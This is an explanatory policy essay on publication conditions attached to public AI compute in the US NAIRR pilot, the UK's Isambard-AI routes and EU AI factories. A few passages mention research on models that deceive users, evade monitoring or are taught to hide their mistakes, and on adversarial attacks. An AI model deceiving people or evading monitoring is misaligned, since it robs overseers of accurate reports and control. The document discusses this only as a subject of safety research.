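# Open-publication conditions on public AI compute and research resources

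## What public AI compute is and why publication is attached to it

Public AI compute is computing time for AI work that a government owns, pays for or brokers, including credits that companies donate to a public programme. Governments have long provided computers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) gives weather forecasting and climate research as familiar uses. AI has raised demand because training and testing large models takes more specialised chips than most universities and small companies can buy. Programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now give researchers and firms access to such chips, often free of charge, and some expect users to make the results public. A publication condition is a term of access that requires or expects this.

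Such conditions raise the question of whether a government that lends computing power can require openness in return, and from whom. The requirement might apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models, or only to academics and smaller firms that have no other source of chips.

### Programmes and allocations

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives researchers and teachers free access to computers, models and data from federal agencies and private partners. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The national funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and a government department jointly award time on them. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from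 the EU and participating countries to buy supercomputers. It also oversees the AI factories, centres that combine an AI-optimised supercomputer with support for companies and scientists. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories run two of the largest research supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, and award up to 60 percent of the time on them through the yearly INCITE competition.

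These programmes are growing. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 12 supercomputers bought and 19 AI factories under way in April 2026. Zenith replaced an older Cambridge machine in the AIRR in October. The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. According to Bruch (2026), NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it. By then, by NSF's count, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners. These include OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, so at least one developer of leading AI models already takes part in a public compute programme as a supplier.

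A successful applicant receives an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time for one named project. Commercial cloud customers, by contrast, pay for whatever they use. *How Isambard works*, the user guide from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, describes a budget set in advance. Each job draws the budget down, no new job starts once too little remains, and unused hours lapse when the project ends.

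Programmes count this time in two units. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour. A node-hour is one server in use for one hour, and a server usually holds several chips. LCRC, a computing centre at Argonne, uses this formula:

GPU-hours = number of nodes × GPUs per node × hours

An Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, so ten nodes running for a day use 240 node-hours, or 960 GPU-hours, and one GPU running for an hour uses a quarter of a node-hour. Node-hours on different machines are not comparable because the nodes have different hardware. For example, a standard node on Isambard 3, a sister machine in Bristol, has no GPU.

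Compute awards vary widely in size. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes an entry-level route offering up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to keep four or five chips running constantly. Under the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), a project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. Spread over a year, the upper figure is about 160 chips in constant use, or 3 percent of Isambard-AI. INCITE expects to award each project between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* reports that the British government valued 160,000 AIRR GPU-hours at more than £500,000. At that rate of a little over £3 an hour, the largest award in the open access call would be worth about £4.4 million.

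To get an allocation, a team writes a proposal. Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot's first call had three pages to describe their scientific goal and timetable, estimate the computing they needed, and name where they planned to publish. They also had to declare any restrictions on the work, such as export-controlled code or health records. They could not include proprietary information, because staff from several sites would read the proposal. INCITE has the same rule. The pilot's reviewers considered the proposal's fit with the theme of the call, the feasibility of the method, and the team's experience and need for the machines.

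Selection differs from programme to programme. INCITE uses an international panel to judge scientific merit, while staff at the computing centres judge whether the project can make good use of the machine. Applicants to the British open access call review one another's proposals, up to five each, and anyone who misses the deadline for reviews forfeits their own application. UKRI then sorts the proposals into tiers and allots the hours partly by lottery. (The "open access" in the name of that call refers to who may apply. It has nothing to do with free access to publications.)

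The legal commitment comes last. British users accept UKRI's terms by logging in and using the machine, and every institution in an INCITE project must sign a user agreement before its researchers get access. A publication condition of this kind is therefore a term in an agreement. It applies to organisations that accept it to get computing time, and it doesn't cover what they do on their own computers.

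### Four kinds of disclosure

"Open" covers several different acts, and a condition that demands one of them may leave out the rest.

The most common form of publication is a paper, which describes what the researchers did and what they found. This is enough for a reader to judge the argument but often too little to repeat the work. Sharing data or code lets another team rerun the analysis, look for errors, or apply the same test to a different model. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own applicants, lists both expectations. Teams should publish their results and should also make all project products public "to the extent possible", which gives them considerable discretion over what to release.

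Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is separate from publishing research about it. A company can publish a paper about a model and keep the weights private. It can also release the weights without disclosing anything about the training data or safety tests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model if they have the necessary tools and computing power, but according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), only a small elite does. Some advocates still want public money to fund open models, and Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* puts fully open-source models first among its recommendations. A funder that wants open models has to require their release explicitly, since a duty to publish results would not clearly cover it.

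Private reporting to the funder is the easiest of the four to mistake for openness. INCITE's lead investigators file quarterly and end-of-year reports, and INCITE applies the same rule to users who pay to keep their results secret. Users of the AI factories submit a report when their allocation ends, according to EuroHPC JU. These reports let the funder check that the time went to the stated purpose, but other researchers learn nothing from them. Acknowledgement rules can also be mistaken for openness. EuroHPC and INCITE expect users to credit the facility in their publications, but a user can comply without publishing anything.

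### The case for a condition

The simplest argument for requiring publication is that taxpayers paid for the machine and should get something back. The organisers of the NAIRR pilot made a version of this argument in their first call. They tied the duty to publish to the programme's "strong public component" and asked for "open, pre-competitive results", meaning findings that many people can use before anyone turns them into a product. According to an article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security policy, universities, non-profits such as Wikimedia and some start-ups produce public goods, which anyone can use, but earn little from them and so have trouble paying for compute. Public compute can fill that gap, but the work becomes a public good only if the users share their results.

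Publication is only one form the return can take, though. A company that keeps its results secret may still hire people, pay taxes and sell something useful. British policy relies partly on this kind of return. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes public compute as crucial to AI innovation and to the government's growth agenda, and it requires every project to aim at benefits within the UK. For any one project, it is hard to establish whether such benefits justify free computing time. A follow-up report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, published in February 2025, treats the evaluation of public benefit as central to the debate over these schemes.

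Publication also lets other people check the work. This matters a great deal for research on AI systems, where results often depend on how researchers chose the test questions or scored the answers. The first NAIRR call gave priority to projects on testing, evaluating and verifying AI systems. If a team reports that its method makes a model harder to attack, another developer needs to see the attacks before relying on the method. A paper alone may not be enough for that, so the need to check work is at least as strong a reason to share code and data as it is to publish papers.

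A third argument for requiring publication is that free computing time for secret commercial work subsidizes one company at the expense of its competitors and of private firms that sell computing. At Department of Energy facilities, users pay no fee if they intend to publish in the open literature and the full cost if they do not, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The facilities also may not compete with an available private service. The UK instead limits the share of a company's project costs that free compute may cover. In both systems a company can address the subsidy concern by putting in its own money, without disclosing anything, so the argument supports a "publish or pay" rule but not a duty to publish that nobody can buy out of.

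### The case against

A publication condition may drive companies away, and the programme would then lose whatever it hoped to gain from their work. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study of the first thirteen factories by a European think tank, suggests that some firms that can afford private compute may prefer to pay for it rather than apply for public machines and wait. The study criticises delays and inflexibility, such as the twelve-month limit on access, but not publication conditions. Its criticisms are evidence that public programmes compete with commercial suppliers for these users, but it has no figures on how many users a publication condition would drive away.

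Trade secrets are the more direct objection. A firm that publishes a training method reveals it to its rivals, and in many countries it may also lose the chance to patent it, because an invention that is already public no longer counts as new. The organisers of the NAIRR pilot told investigators who expected commercial intellectual property to work directly with computing providers that could accommodate it. A duty to publish results need not cover everything that went into them, which narrows the conflict. INCITE, for instance, does not treat a project as proprietary merely because it uses proprietary software or input data.

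Publication can also create security risks. A study of how to break a model's safeguards helps both the people who repair them and the people who want to break them, and some projects depend on medical records or other data that nobody should publish. NAIRR has a separate branch for sensitive data, NAIRR Secure, under the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. UKRI says research partnerships should be as open as possible and "as secure as necessary". Both arrangements keep openness for research in general. Most projects on public machines raise no such danger, so security seems a better reason for exceptions, delays and partial disclosure than for having no publication condition. However, the exceptions would apply especially often to AI safety work, since its purpose is often to find out how a model can go wrong.

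### Frontier developers and unpublished safety research

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have the strongest models before anyone else, so they can see the models' faults first. Their staff study whether a model will deceive its users, help with an attack or evade monitoring, and they test ways to prevent this. The companies publish part of this safety research, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much is unpublished or whether the unpublished part is less reassuring.

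The public goods argument applies even though the companies are rich. Suppose one developer discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Every other developer using the method would want to know, and so would regulators and academic researchers. But the company that publishes the finding may reveal a technique to competitors or attract bad press for its own product, so it has reason to publish less than would be useful to everyone else.

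University researchers build careers on papers and would usually publish even if no condition required it. The added disclosure, meaning what becomes public only because of the condition, may therefore be small. It could be much larger for a frontier developer, if the developer applied for public compute at all.

Some programmes do not accept applications from large companies. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, public agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible applicants, but not large companies. INCITE and the British entry-level route do accept proposals from industry. A bigger obstacle to large AI companies applying is that they have their own machines. Interface put the size of Colossus, the AI company xAI's supercomputer, at 200,000 AI chips in October 2025. Counting all chips as equal, a machine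 of that size would use up the largest award in the British open access call in seven hours.

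## Deciding what must be published and how firmly: the US NAIRR pilot

Whoever the applicant is, a publication condition can achieve no more than its wording allows. Five questions cover most of what matters in such a clause:

1. What must the recipient disclose? It may be a paper, the data and code behind the paper, a trained model or only a summary.
2. How binding is the verb? "Must" creates a duty, "is expected to" creates something weaker, and "is encouraged to" leaves the choice to the recipient.
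3. By when? Without a deadline a duty is hard to breach, since the recipient can always answer that the paper is still in preparation.
4. With what exceptions? Trade secrets, patents, personal data and security are the usual candidates, and it matters who decides whether one of them applies.
5. What follows a breach? The funder might do nothing, turn down the recipient's next application or charge for the computing time.

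The NAIRR pilot's publication condition is only a few sentences long. In the instructions for the first call, in 2024, the organisers wrote that they expected teams to publish their results. They added that "all project results must be open and publishable".

### Results and products

The organisers did not define "results". Teams could publish them in the scientific literature or make them public in some other way, so a technical report on a website would be as acceptable as a journal article. The wording did not clearly cover data, code or a trained model.

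The condition later became broader, and the version that Columbia University gives its applicants also covers "all project products". The pilot does not define "products" either, but NSF uses the word in its reporting rules for grants. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's call for bids to run the permanent programme, includes these rules, which refer to "publications, and other specific products". A product is therefore probably anything a project makes, including software and models.

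The change could matter a great deal for some projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes researchers at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture who are using NAIRR computers and more than 134 million images paired with text to train a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases. A paper on the model's accuracy would satisfy the 2024 wording. Under the newer wording, the team should also release the model if it can, and the model would be far more useful to an agricultural adviser than the paper.

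The qualification "to the extent possible" weakens this requirement. The condition doesn't list acceptable reasons for withholding something or say who judges them, so in practice the team decides. Read literally, the phrase is strict, because uploading a file is nearly always possible. But a start-up that thought its model too valuable to give away could probably keep it and still believe it had complied.

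The pilot posts the title, abstract, and lead investigator's name and affiliation for every supported project on its website, regardless of what the team publishes. No project can therefore be entirely secret, and anyone can look up the investigator's later papers to see whether the work led to a publication.

### "Expected" and "must"

The two verbs in the condition are hard to reconcile. A natural reading is that "must be open and publishable" limits which projects qualify, and only the expectation covers what a team does once it has its results. A result is publishable if nothing prevents its publication, such as a confidentiality agreement or an export control. On this reading, a team may not bring work that it already knows it cannot publish. If "must" meant that every team had to publish, there would be no reason to say that teams are expected to.

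An official who wanted to insist on publication could rely on the word "open", since an unpublished result may be publishable but is hardly open. The team could reply that the organisers used the word "expected" for the act of publishing itself.

A team might test a new defence against attacks on language models and find that it doesn't work. Other researchers would save time by knowing this, but conferences tend to prefer positive results, so the team has little reason to write up the failure. If it moves on without publishing, it will disappoint the organisers but probably won't break a rule.

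The newer wording uses "must" for results and "expected" for products. Publishing a trained model is therefore expected rather than required, and only to the extent possible.

### Deadlines and reports

The first call required applicants to give a timeline for their publication plans but set no deadline, so each team could choose a date that suited its field. The instructions do not make that date a commitment. The six criteria for judging proposals do not include the publication plan, so a vague plan would not hurt a team's proposal, at least under the written criteria.

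The reporting schedule was clearer, although the organisers used "expected" here too. Teams were to send updates of about two paragraphs after the first and third months, then a three-page final report. The organisers intended projects to finish within six months. Under a later call, awards ran for twelve months and the second update moved to the sixth month, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*.

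A final report filed when the computing ends will often be too early to list the resulting papers, because writing and peer review can take longer than the project did. To find out whether a team had published, the pilot's staff would need to check again about a year later.

### Commercial work and dangerous findings

The only possible exception to the first call's rule that all results must be open is for projects with commercial intellectual property, which the organisers refer to providers that can accommodate it. They did not say whether such a project stays in the pilot. If so, it is exempt from the rule, and the provider, which may be a private company, sets the terms. Otherwise, the organisers are only directing commercial projects elsewhere. A start-up would want to know which before applying, since it would presumably have to pay outside the pilot.

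Declaring a restriction such as an export control helps staff find a suitable machine, but the team must still meet the open-publication condition. The organisers made no general exception for results that would be dangerous to publish.

That omission matters because the first call gave top priority to safety research, with an emphasis on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and put projects in health care, the environment and education second. The organisers wanted work on testing and evaluation, on making models more accurate while controlling bias, on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and on protecting models from adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). They also wanted ways to ensure that models respect societal values and safety guarantees.

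A team that studies adversarial attacks may find a method that works on models already in public use. Security researchers commonly give a product's maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. A NAIRR team could do the same, since it has no publication deadline, but it has no agreed period to cite if someone complains about the delay. It also has no stated ground for withholding a dangerous detail permanently.

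Safety research no longer comes first. The Rhode Island notice lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of five subject areas, alongside cancer treatment, farming and power grids, manufacturing, and the environment. When NSF sought an operator for the permanent programme in 2025, it put interpretability, security and trust last among four goals.

### The consequences of not publishing

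The organisers set no penalty for failing to publish. By the time anyone noticed, the team would have used its computing time, so the pilot's only remaining leverage would be over the team's next application. NSF uses similar leverage with its ordinary grants. If an investigator fails to file a required report, NSF delays further funding and pending proposals for every lead investigator on the grant. Grant holders must also write a summary of their outcomes for the general public, which NSF posts exactly as submitted. A team can satisfy these reporting rules without writing a paper, though.

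Some NAIRR users already have these duties through their research funding. The pilot provides infrastructure but no research money, and its FAQ says applicants should already have funding for their research. A team funded by an NSF grant must report publicly on its work whether or not it uses NAIRR. The pilot's condition probably adds little disclosure for such a team and more for one with private funding.

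### Recipients and donors

Companies can apply, but only if they are start-ups or small businesses with federal grants. Some machines have narrower rules. The pilot sets no limit on requests, so a small company may ask for as much computing time as it can justify.

NSF's totals do not separate companies from universities, so it is harder to say how many companies have received resources from the pilot. Two of the projects NSF highlights, the agricultural model and a UC San Diego system for planning cervical cancer radiotherapy, are academic. Companies could be counted using the affiliations on the pilot's website.

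Large AI companies take part as donors. NSF's launch announcement listed Google and Meta among the partners, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also listed Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which are known for their work on open models. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports contributions from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Intel and IBM, and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Microsoft describes itself as a "lead supporter" of the pilot.

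Companies that donate resources to the NAIRR pilot do not have to publish in return. The publication condition applies to "teams who receive NAIRR Pilot access", not to companies that supply models or cloud credits. OpenAI, for example, can let academics study its models through the pilot while keeping its own research on those models private.

The donations may still lead to some disclosure about frontier models. Suppose a university team uses donated access to test how often a company's model gives dangerous medical advice. The team's results must be publishable, so the company should not be able to suppress them merely because it supplied the model. But the team would not normally learn what the company found in its own tests before release, and a condition on frontier developers would aim to make those findings public.

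A NAIRR Pilot presentation from March 2026 lists a newer type of project called "Deep Partnerships", which are close collaborations with selected resource providers, alongside ordinary research projects, teaching projects and small starter projects. If a donor company's staff did research jointly with an academic team, their findings would be project results, and the publication condition would seem to cover them. It would not cover anything the company did outside the project. Even so, such a partnership is probably the closest the pilot could come to binding a frontier developer.

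### Projects and papers

The pilot has grown quickly. NSF counted more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, or about 22 a month. Bruch puts the total at about 900 after two and a half years, so the pilot added about 40 a month over the following year.

NSF did not say how many papers the pilot had produced when it announced the new Operations Center in September 2026, and neither did Bruch. The programme expects every team to publish, but without a figure nobody outside it can tell whether the expectation works.

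NSF has suggested that the centre track the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. This would be a reasonable measure of the programme's influence, but a poor one of compliance. Suppose 40 projects produce 60 papers between them. The total looks healthy even if 15 of the projects published nothing. To measure compliance, the centre would need to count projects:

publication rate = finished projects with at least one public output ÷ all finished projects

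In the example, the rate is 25 out of 40, or about 63 percent. The centre would have to wait a year or two after each project ended to calculate a fair rate. Even a high rate would not show that the condition caused the publications, since most academics publish anyway. To test that, one would want to compare NAIRR teams with similar teams that received computing time without a condition.

NSF's list of possible measures also includes patents and start-ups, which fit awkwardly with the first call's request for "pre-competitive" results. A team can patent and still publish if it files its application in time. But if NSF judges the programme partly by the companies it helps create, officials have a reason to be lenient with a team that wants to keep its method secret.

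### The Task Force, Congress and the permanent programme

The federal NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set out how to build NAIRR a year before the pilot began. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) presented the problem as one of access, since advanced AI research was often out of reach for people outside well-resourced companies and universities. The pilot's organisers chose to pursue openness as well as access, though neither requires the other. A programme could widen access and let its users keep their results private, or serve only a few elite laboratories and require them to publish everything.

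Congress has been considering the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent. Neither the House nor the Senate version would require users to publish. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NSF would write guidelines to encourage open source for resources "developed to administer the NAIRR". That covers the programme's own tools, such as its web portal, but not what researchers make with them.

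The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) goes somewhat further and would also encourage open source for software developed with NAIRR resources. But this encouragement is weaker than the pilot's expectation, and it covers only software, so a team could release its code without ever reporting its findings. It is also uncertain whether "software" includes model weights.

Both versions would let NSF charge fees as long as it kept a free tier. Fees could vary by type of user and institution, but neither version ties them to whether the user publishes. Both also exclude large companies by default. The directors of NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could jointly admit others, by category in the House version and one at a time in the Senate version. The statute would not require a frontier developer admitted this way to publish anything.

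The House bill advanced further than the Senate's. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed that vote as the latest action. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in April. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that Congress was unlikely to act on the main questions about AI before the November elections. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

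NSF has gone ahead without the law. In its call for bids, it asked the Operations Center to set security requirements while "emphasizing research integrity principles of openness, reciprocity, and transparency", but this puts no duty on users. The centre has a year from the award to propose how it will handle allocations and user support, and two years to complete the handover from the pilot's teams. The proposal is due in about September 2027, which would be a good time to revise the publication condition. NSF and the centre could issue new application instructions that replace "expected" with "must", add a deadline and list the exceptions, without waiting for Congress.

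## Deciding who may apply and on what terms: the UK AI Research Resource and EU AI factories

The NAIRR pilot applies the same publication condition to every research team it admits. The UK and the EU offer several application routes to their AI supercomputers, each with its own rules on who may apply and for what purpose. Whether a company must publish can therefore depend on the route it takes.

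### The British routes

UKRI and the British government have opened at least eight routes to the AI Research Resource. Two are open for applications all year. Gateway is for newcomers and teams that want to test their code, and is open to universities, charities and businesses of any size. Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product they have not yet launched. UKRI aims to give these firms access within two weeks of applying, so they can respond quickly to market opportunities.

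Most of the larger awards have come through calls with a closing date. UKRI expected applicants to its Innovator route to have already used a Gateway award, and treated the first month as a trial for those who had not. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered up to a million GPU-hours for AI research in fields such as nuclear fusion and medicine, and the AI open access call followed in 2026. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was the only call closed to companies. In July 2026, *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized firms credits with commercial cloud providers instead of time on a public machine.

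Start-ups have a separate route through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government programme that backs British AI companies. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, a small number of "strategically significant" companies can get up to 1 million GPU-hours each.

None of these calls explicitly requires publication. The separate contract for Isambard-AI could still do so, and the last column of the table shows where.

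| Route | Size of award | Period of use | Eligible applicants | Possible publication duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Research organisations, charities, businesses of any size | Isambard-AI contract, if the project runs there |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Small and medium-sized firms | Isambard-AI contract, if the project runs there |
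| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | Research organisations, charities, businesses of any size | Isambard-AI contract, if the project ran there |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated | Research organisations, charities, UK-registered businesses | Isambard-AI contract, if the project ran there |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Academia, industry, public sector | Isambard-AI contract |
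| Sovereign AI call (closed July 2025) | Not stated | "Short term" | Universities and public research organisations | Isambard-AI contract |
| Sovereign AI start-up offer | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated | UK start-ups | Isambard-AI contract, if the project runs there |
| Cloud pilot (closed July 2026) | Up to £400,000 of credits | Not stated | Small and medium-sized firms | None stated |

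The published selection criteria do not include publication plans either. For Gateway and Rapid Access, officials check that the project is in scope, that the machine would add value and that nobody has raised a compliance concern. Assessors for the cloud pilot consider whether a project could advance knowledge, but a firm can advance its own knowledge without sharing it. The pilot's organisers expect firms to take part in surveys and interviews about their results, but outside evaluators anonymise the answers before officials see them, and a firm may withdraw from the evaluation at any point.

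UKRI sends its full award terms with the offer letter, so applicants may not learn everything they have to disclose until they have won.

### The duty to publish on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI users must accept a contract with the University of Bristol that includes a duty to publish. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms*, as they stood in April 2026, users agree to disseminate the "useful results" of all their research on the machine to the public and to others who could benefit. A later clause is stricter: "all results must be freely made available for wider societal benefit". The British duty is firmer as written than that of the NAIRR pilot, which only expects its teams to publish.

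Under the first clause, a team could reasonably decide that a failed experiment is not useful and leave it unpublished. The second clause does not distinguish between useful results and others. Neither clause sets a deadline or defines "results". A trained model may well count as a result, because another part of the contract refers to "computational results" that users derive from their data. But "freely made available" could mean free to read or free to use. A company might publish a full account of its model at no charge and still sell access to the model.

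Users keep their intellectual property. The university's grant from UKRI, which Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1* reproduces in part, gives the rights to whoever generates the results, unless the parties agree otherwise. The duty to disseminate the results applies whether or not they are protected by such rights. A firm could therefore patent a new training method, but it would still have to explain publicly how the method works.

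The contract has no stated exception for dangerous findings or trade secrets. It does forbid users to breach "any duty of confidentiality", which could become a large loophole because a company can create such a duty by signing a non-disclosure agreement with a partner. Users may also process sensitive government material on the machine if they protect it properly, and they must obey export controls. They could hardly do either while publishing everything, so some results must be exempt in practice. The contract does not specify who decides which results are exempt.

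To enforce the terms, the university can ask for information to check compliance, suspend access, close accounts after a material breach and sue for its losses. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* also allows it to report a breach to the funder that awarded the time. These powers are of little use against a team that never publishes, because the team will usually have used its computing time before anyone expects a paper, as with NAIRR. The university would also struggle to show what it lost because a paper did not appear.

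UKRI can require the university to report on the outputs of the Isambard-AI grant for up to seven years after the grant ends. This would be long enough to find out which projects had published, if UKRI asked for the figures project by project.

### Companies and the ban on commercial use

The Isambard-AI contract covers companies as well as universities. Each user accepts it on behalf of an "institution or other legal entity", and the publication clauses have no exception for businesses. If a frontier developer with a UK-registered company won a Gateway award, it would have to publish the results of its work on Isambard-AI, but the award's 10,000 GPU-hours would be too few to matter to it.

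It is unclear whether a company may use the machine for business. The contract forbids "any commercial use" and rules out research for private or commercial gain, yet Rapid Access exists to help firms develop products for the market. In the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, a member of the supercomputing centre reports that the start-up Doubleword runs inference (using trained models to answer requests) on Isambard-AI at 90 to 95 percent below the cost of other leading providers. This may be only a trial, but if paying customers send the requests, the work would be hard to call non-commercial.

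The contradiction probably arises because the terms predate the routes the government has since opened for businesses to use the machine. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4* dates the grant for the machine to October 2023 and gives its purpose as AI safety research and work by universities, non-profits and public bodies. Companies are not on the list, and the grant terms treat the absence of commercial use as a "fundamental assumption".

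Officials could reconcile the two by reading "commercial use" narrowly, as selling a service that runs on the machine. Research before a product launch would then be acceptable. The clause on commercial gain would still be a problem, because most start-ups seek such gain, and companies would still have a duty to publish. UKRI's offer letters may give companies different terms, in which case the published contract would not reliably show their obligations.

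The contract may also have changed. In August 2026, the menu beside the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *End User License Terms* listed only two schedules, on data processing and software licences. It no longer listed the grant terms or the project description. A start-up that wants to keep its results secret should get written agreement from both UKRI and the university before running its first job.

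Enforcement against companies is also unlikely because the university has little reason to pursue a company that the government selected for its commercial promise. The university holds the contract that requires publication, but other bodies decide which companies get access and for what purpose. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access* explains that the centre does not allocate most of its machine's computing time. UKRI and the government's business department choose most of the projects, and Sovereign AI chooses the start-ups.

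### Matching money and equity

British programmes do ask companies for something in return. UKRI limits the share of a project's eligible costs that free compute may cover, and the company must fund the rest. For a small firm, the limit is 70 percent for industrial research and 45 percent for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. Large companies, where a route admits them, have limits of 50 and 25 percent. If r is the limit, then:

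smallest own contribution = value of compute × (1 − r) ÷ r

The government's valuation implies a rate of a little over £3 per GPU-hour, which makes a Rapid Access award worth about £62,000. A small firm doing experimental development would have to spend at least £76,000 of its own money on the project. A full Gateway award is worth half as much, and a large company receiving one would have to spend about £94,000. The UK government set no limit for large companies in the AI open access call, which suggests it did not expect to support them there.

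The company spends the matching funds on its own project, for example on its engineers' salaries. The funds limit the subsidy and show that the company takes the work seriously, but they do not give the public anything back. Universities do not have to match the value of their compute, so the exchange is roughly that academics publish and companies pay part of the cost.

The Isambard-AI contract supports this interpretation. A single clause requires all results to be freely available and users to comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which restricts how public bodies may favour particular businesses. The drafters seem to have seen open results as part of the justification for free computing time. If companies may keep their results private, free computing time has to be justified by the subsidy limits alone.

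Sovereign AI has also sought a financial return. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that the London start-up Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model. The programme's venture arm got an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round. At the same rate as before, the computing time is worth about £1.6 million. The option is a modest return, since the government would normally have to pay for any shares it took. If Cosine does well, though, the option could earn the Treasury more than a published paper would.

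Sovereign AI comes closest to openness in a separate programme that funds datasets and automated laboratories, which it wants to be accessible to the founders and firms that need them. This access is narrower than publication, but it would help other companies more than a paper that describes a dataset without providing it.

The government could probably ask start-ups to publish in return for compute. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million GPU-hours a year, even if all 5,448 of its AI chips ran constantly. The programme might therefore still use all its available time if it turned away every start-up that refused to publish. However, the offer had no stated publication duty, so the number of applications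 shows demand for compute but not what conditions applicants would accept.

Some of these applicants are building what Sovereign AI calls frontier models. These applicants are much smaller than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but they are the closest to frontier developers among those that depend on British public compute.

### The European routes

EuroHPC's rules separate open research from commercial innovation more clearly. Under *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC JU offers computing time for "Open Science research", whose results must be available for open access. Any European organisation may apply, including large industrial companies, and the condition depends on the kind of work rather than the kind of applicant.

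EuroHPC JU runs two calls for access to the AI factories. The call for industrial innovation is only for applicants from industry, while the call for science and collaborative EU projects is open to universities, public authorities and industry. A company with a suitable project can therefore choose between them, and the industrial call is the obvious choice if it wants to keep its method secret. Access through both calls is free.

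Users of the AI factories generally agree to credit the facility in any related publications, submit a final report to the funder and contribute to dissemination events. Only the events require a company to tell outsiders anything. A speaker can tell other firms that a model worked well and saved money without explaining how the company trained it. These duties help EuroHPC show that the programme is useful, but they give other researchers little to build on.

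EuroHPC lists the same three duties for its supercomputers in general, including those it offers for open science, so open-science results become public mainly because of how open science is defined. The documents for each call contain more detailed conditions. A company should check whether they allow EuroHPC to publish any of the final report. It should also check how much it must reveal at an event, because keeping the report confidential is of limited value if the company has to present the same results to an audience.

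The European arrangement asks less of companies than the wording of the Isambard-AI contract does, but it is easier to understand. A start-up on the industrial route doesn't have to reconcile a product launch with a ban on commercial gain. (The EU does sometimes ask companies for more, as with its prizes that require winners to release an open model.)

### Free and paid time in EU law

EuroHPC allocates computing time under Council Regulation 2021/1173. A 2024 amendment, Regulation 2024/1732, added the AI factories to its work. Under the 2021 regulation, time is free for public-sector users and for companies' work on EU-funded research projects, such as those with grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Small and medium-sized firms can also get free time for private innovation. These categories depend on who the user is and who funds the research, so a small firm does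 not have to publish to get free time.

Commercial users outside these categories pay market prices. The regulation caps this use at 20 percent of each supercomputer's total time, which keeps most of the capacity for research and innovation. Companies that pay market prices get no subsidy, so there is little reason to require them to publish.

Large companies that get free computing time through a Horizon Europe project may face a firmer duty to publish than start-ups on the industrial route. Horizon Europe's standard grant agreement requires them to disseminate their results as soon as feasible, unless intellectual property, security or another legitimate interest justifies withholding them. Peer-reviewed papers must be open access. As with NAIRR teams that hold NSF grants, the strongest publication duty may come from the research grant rather than from the computing programme.

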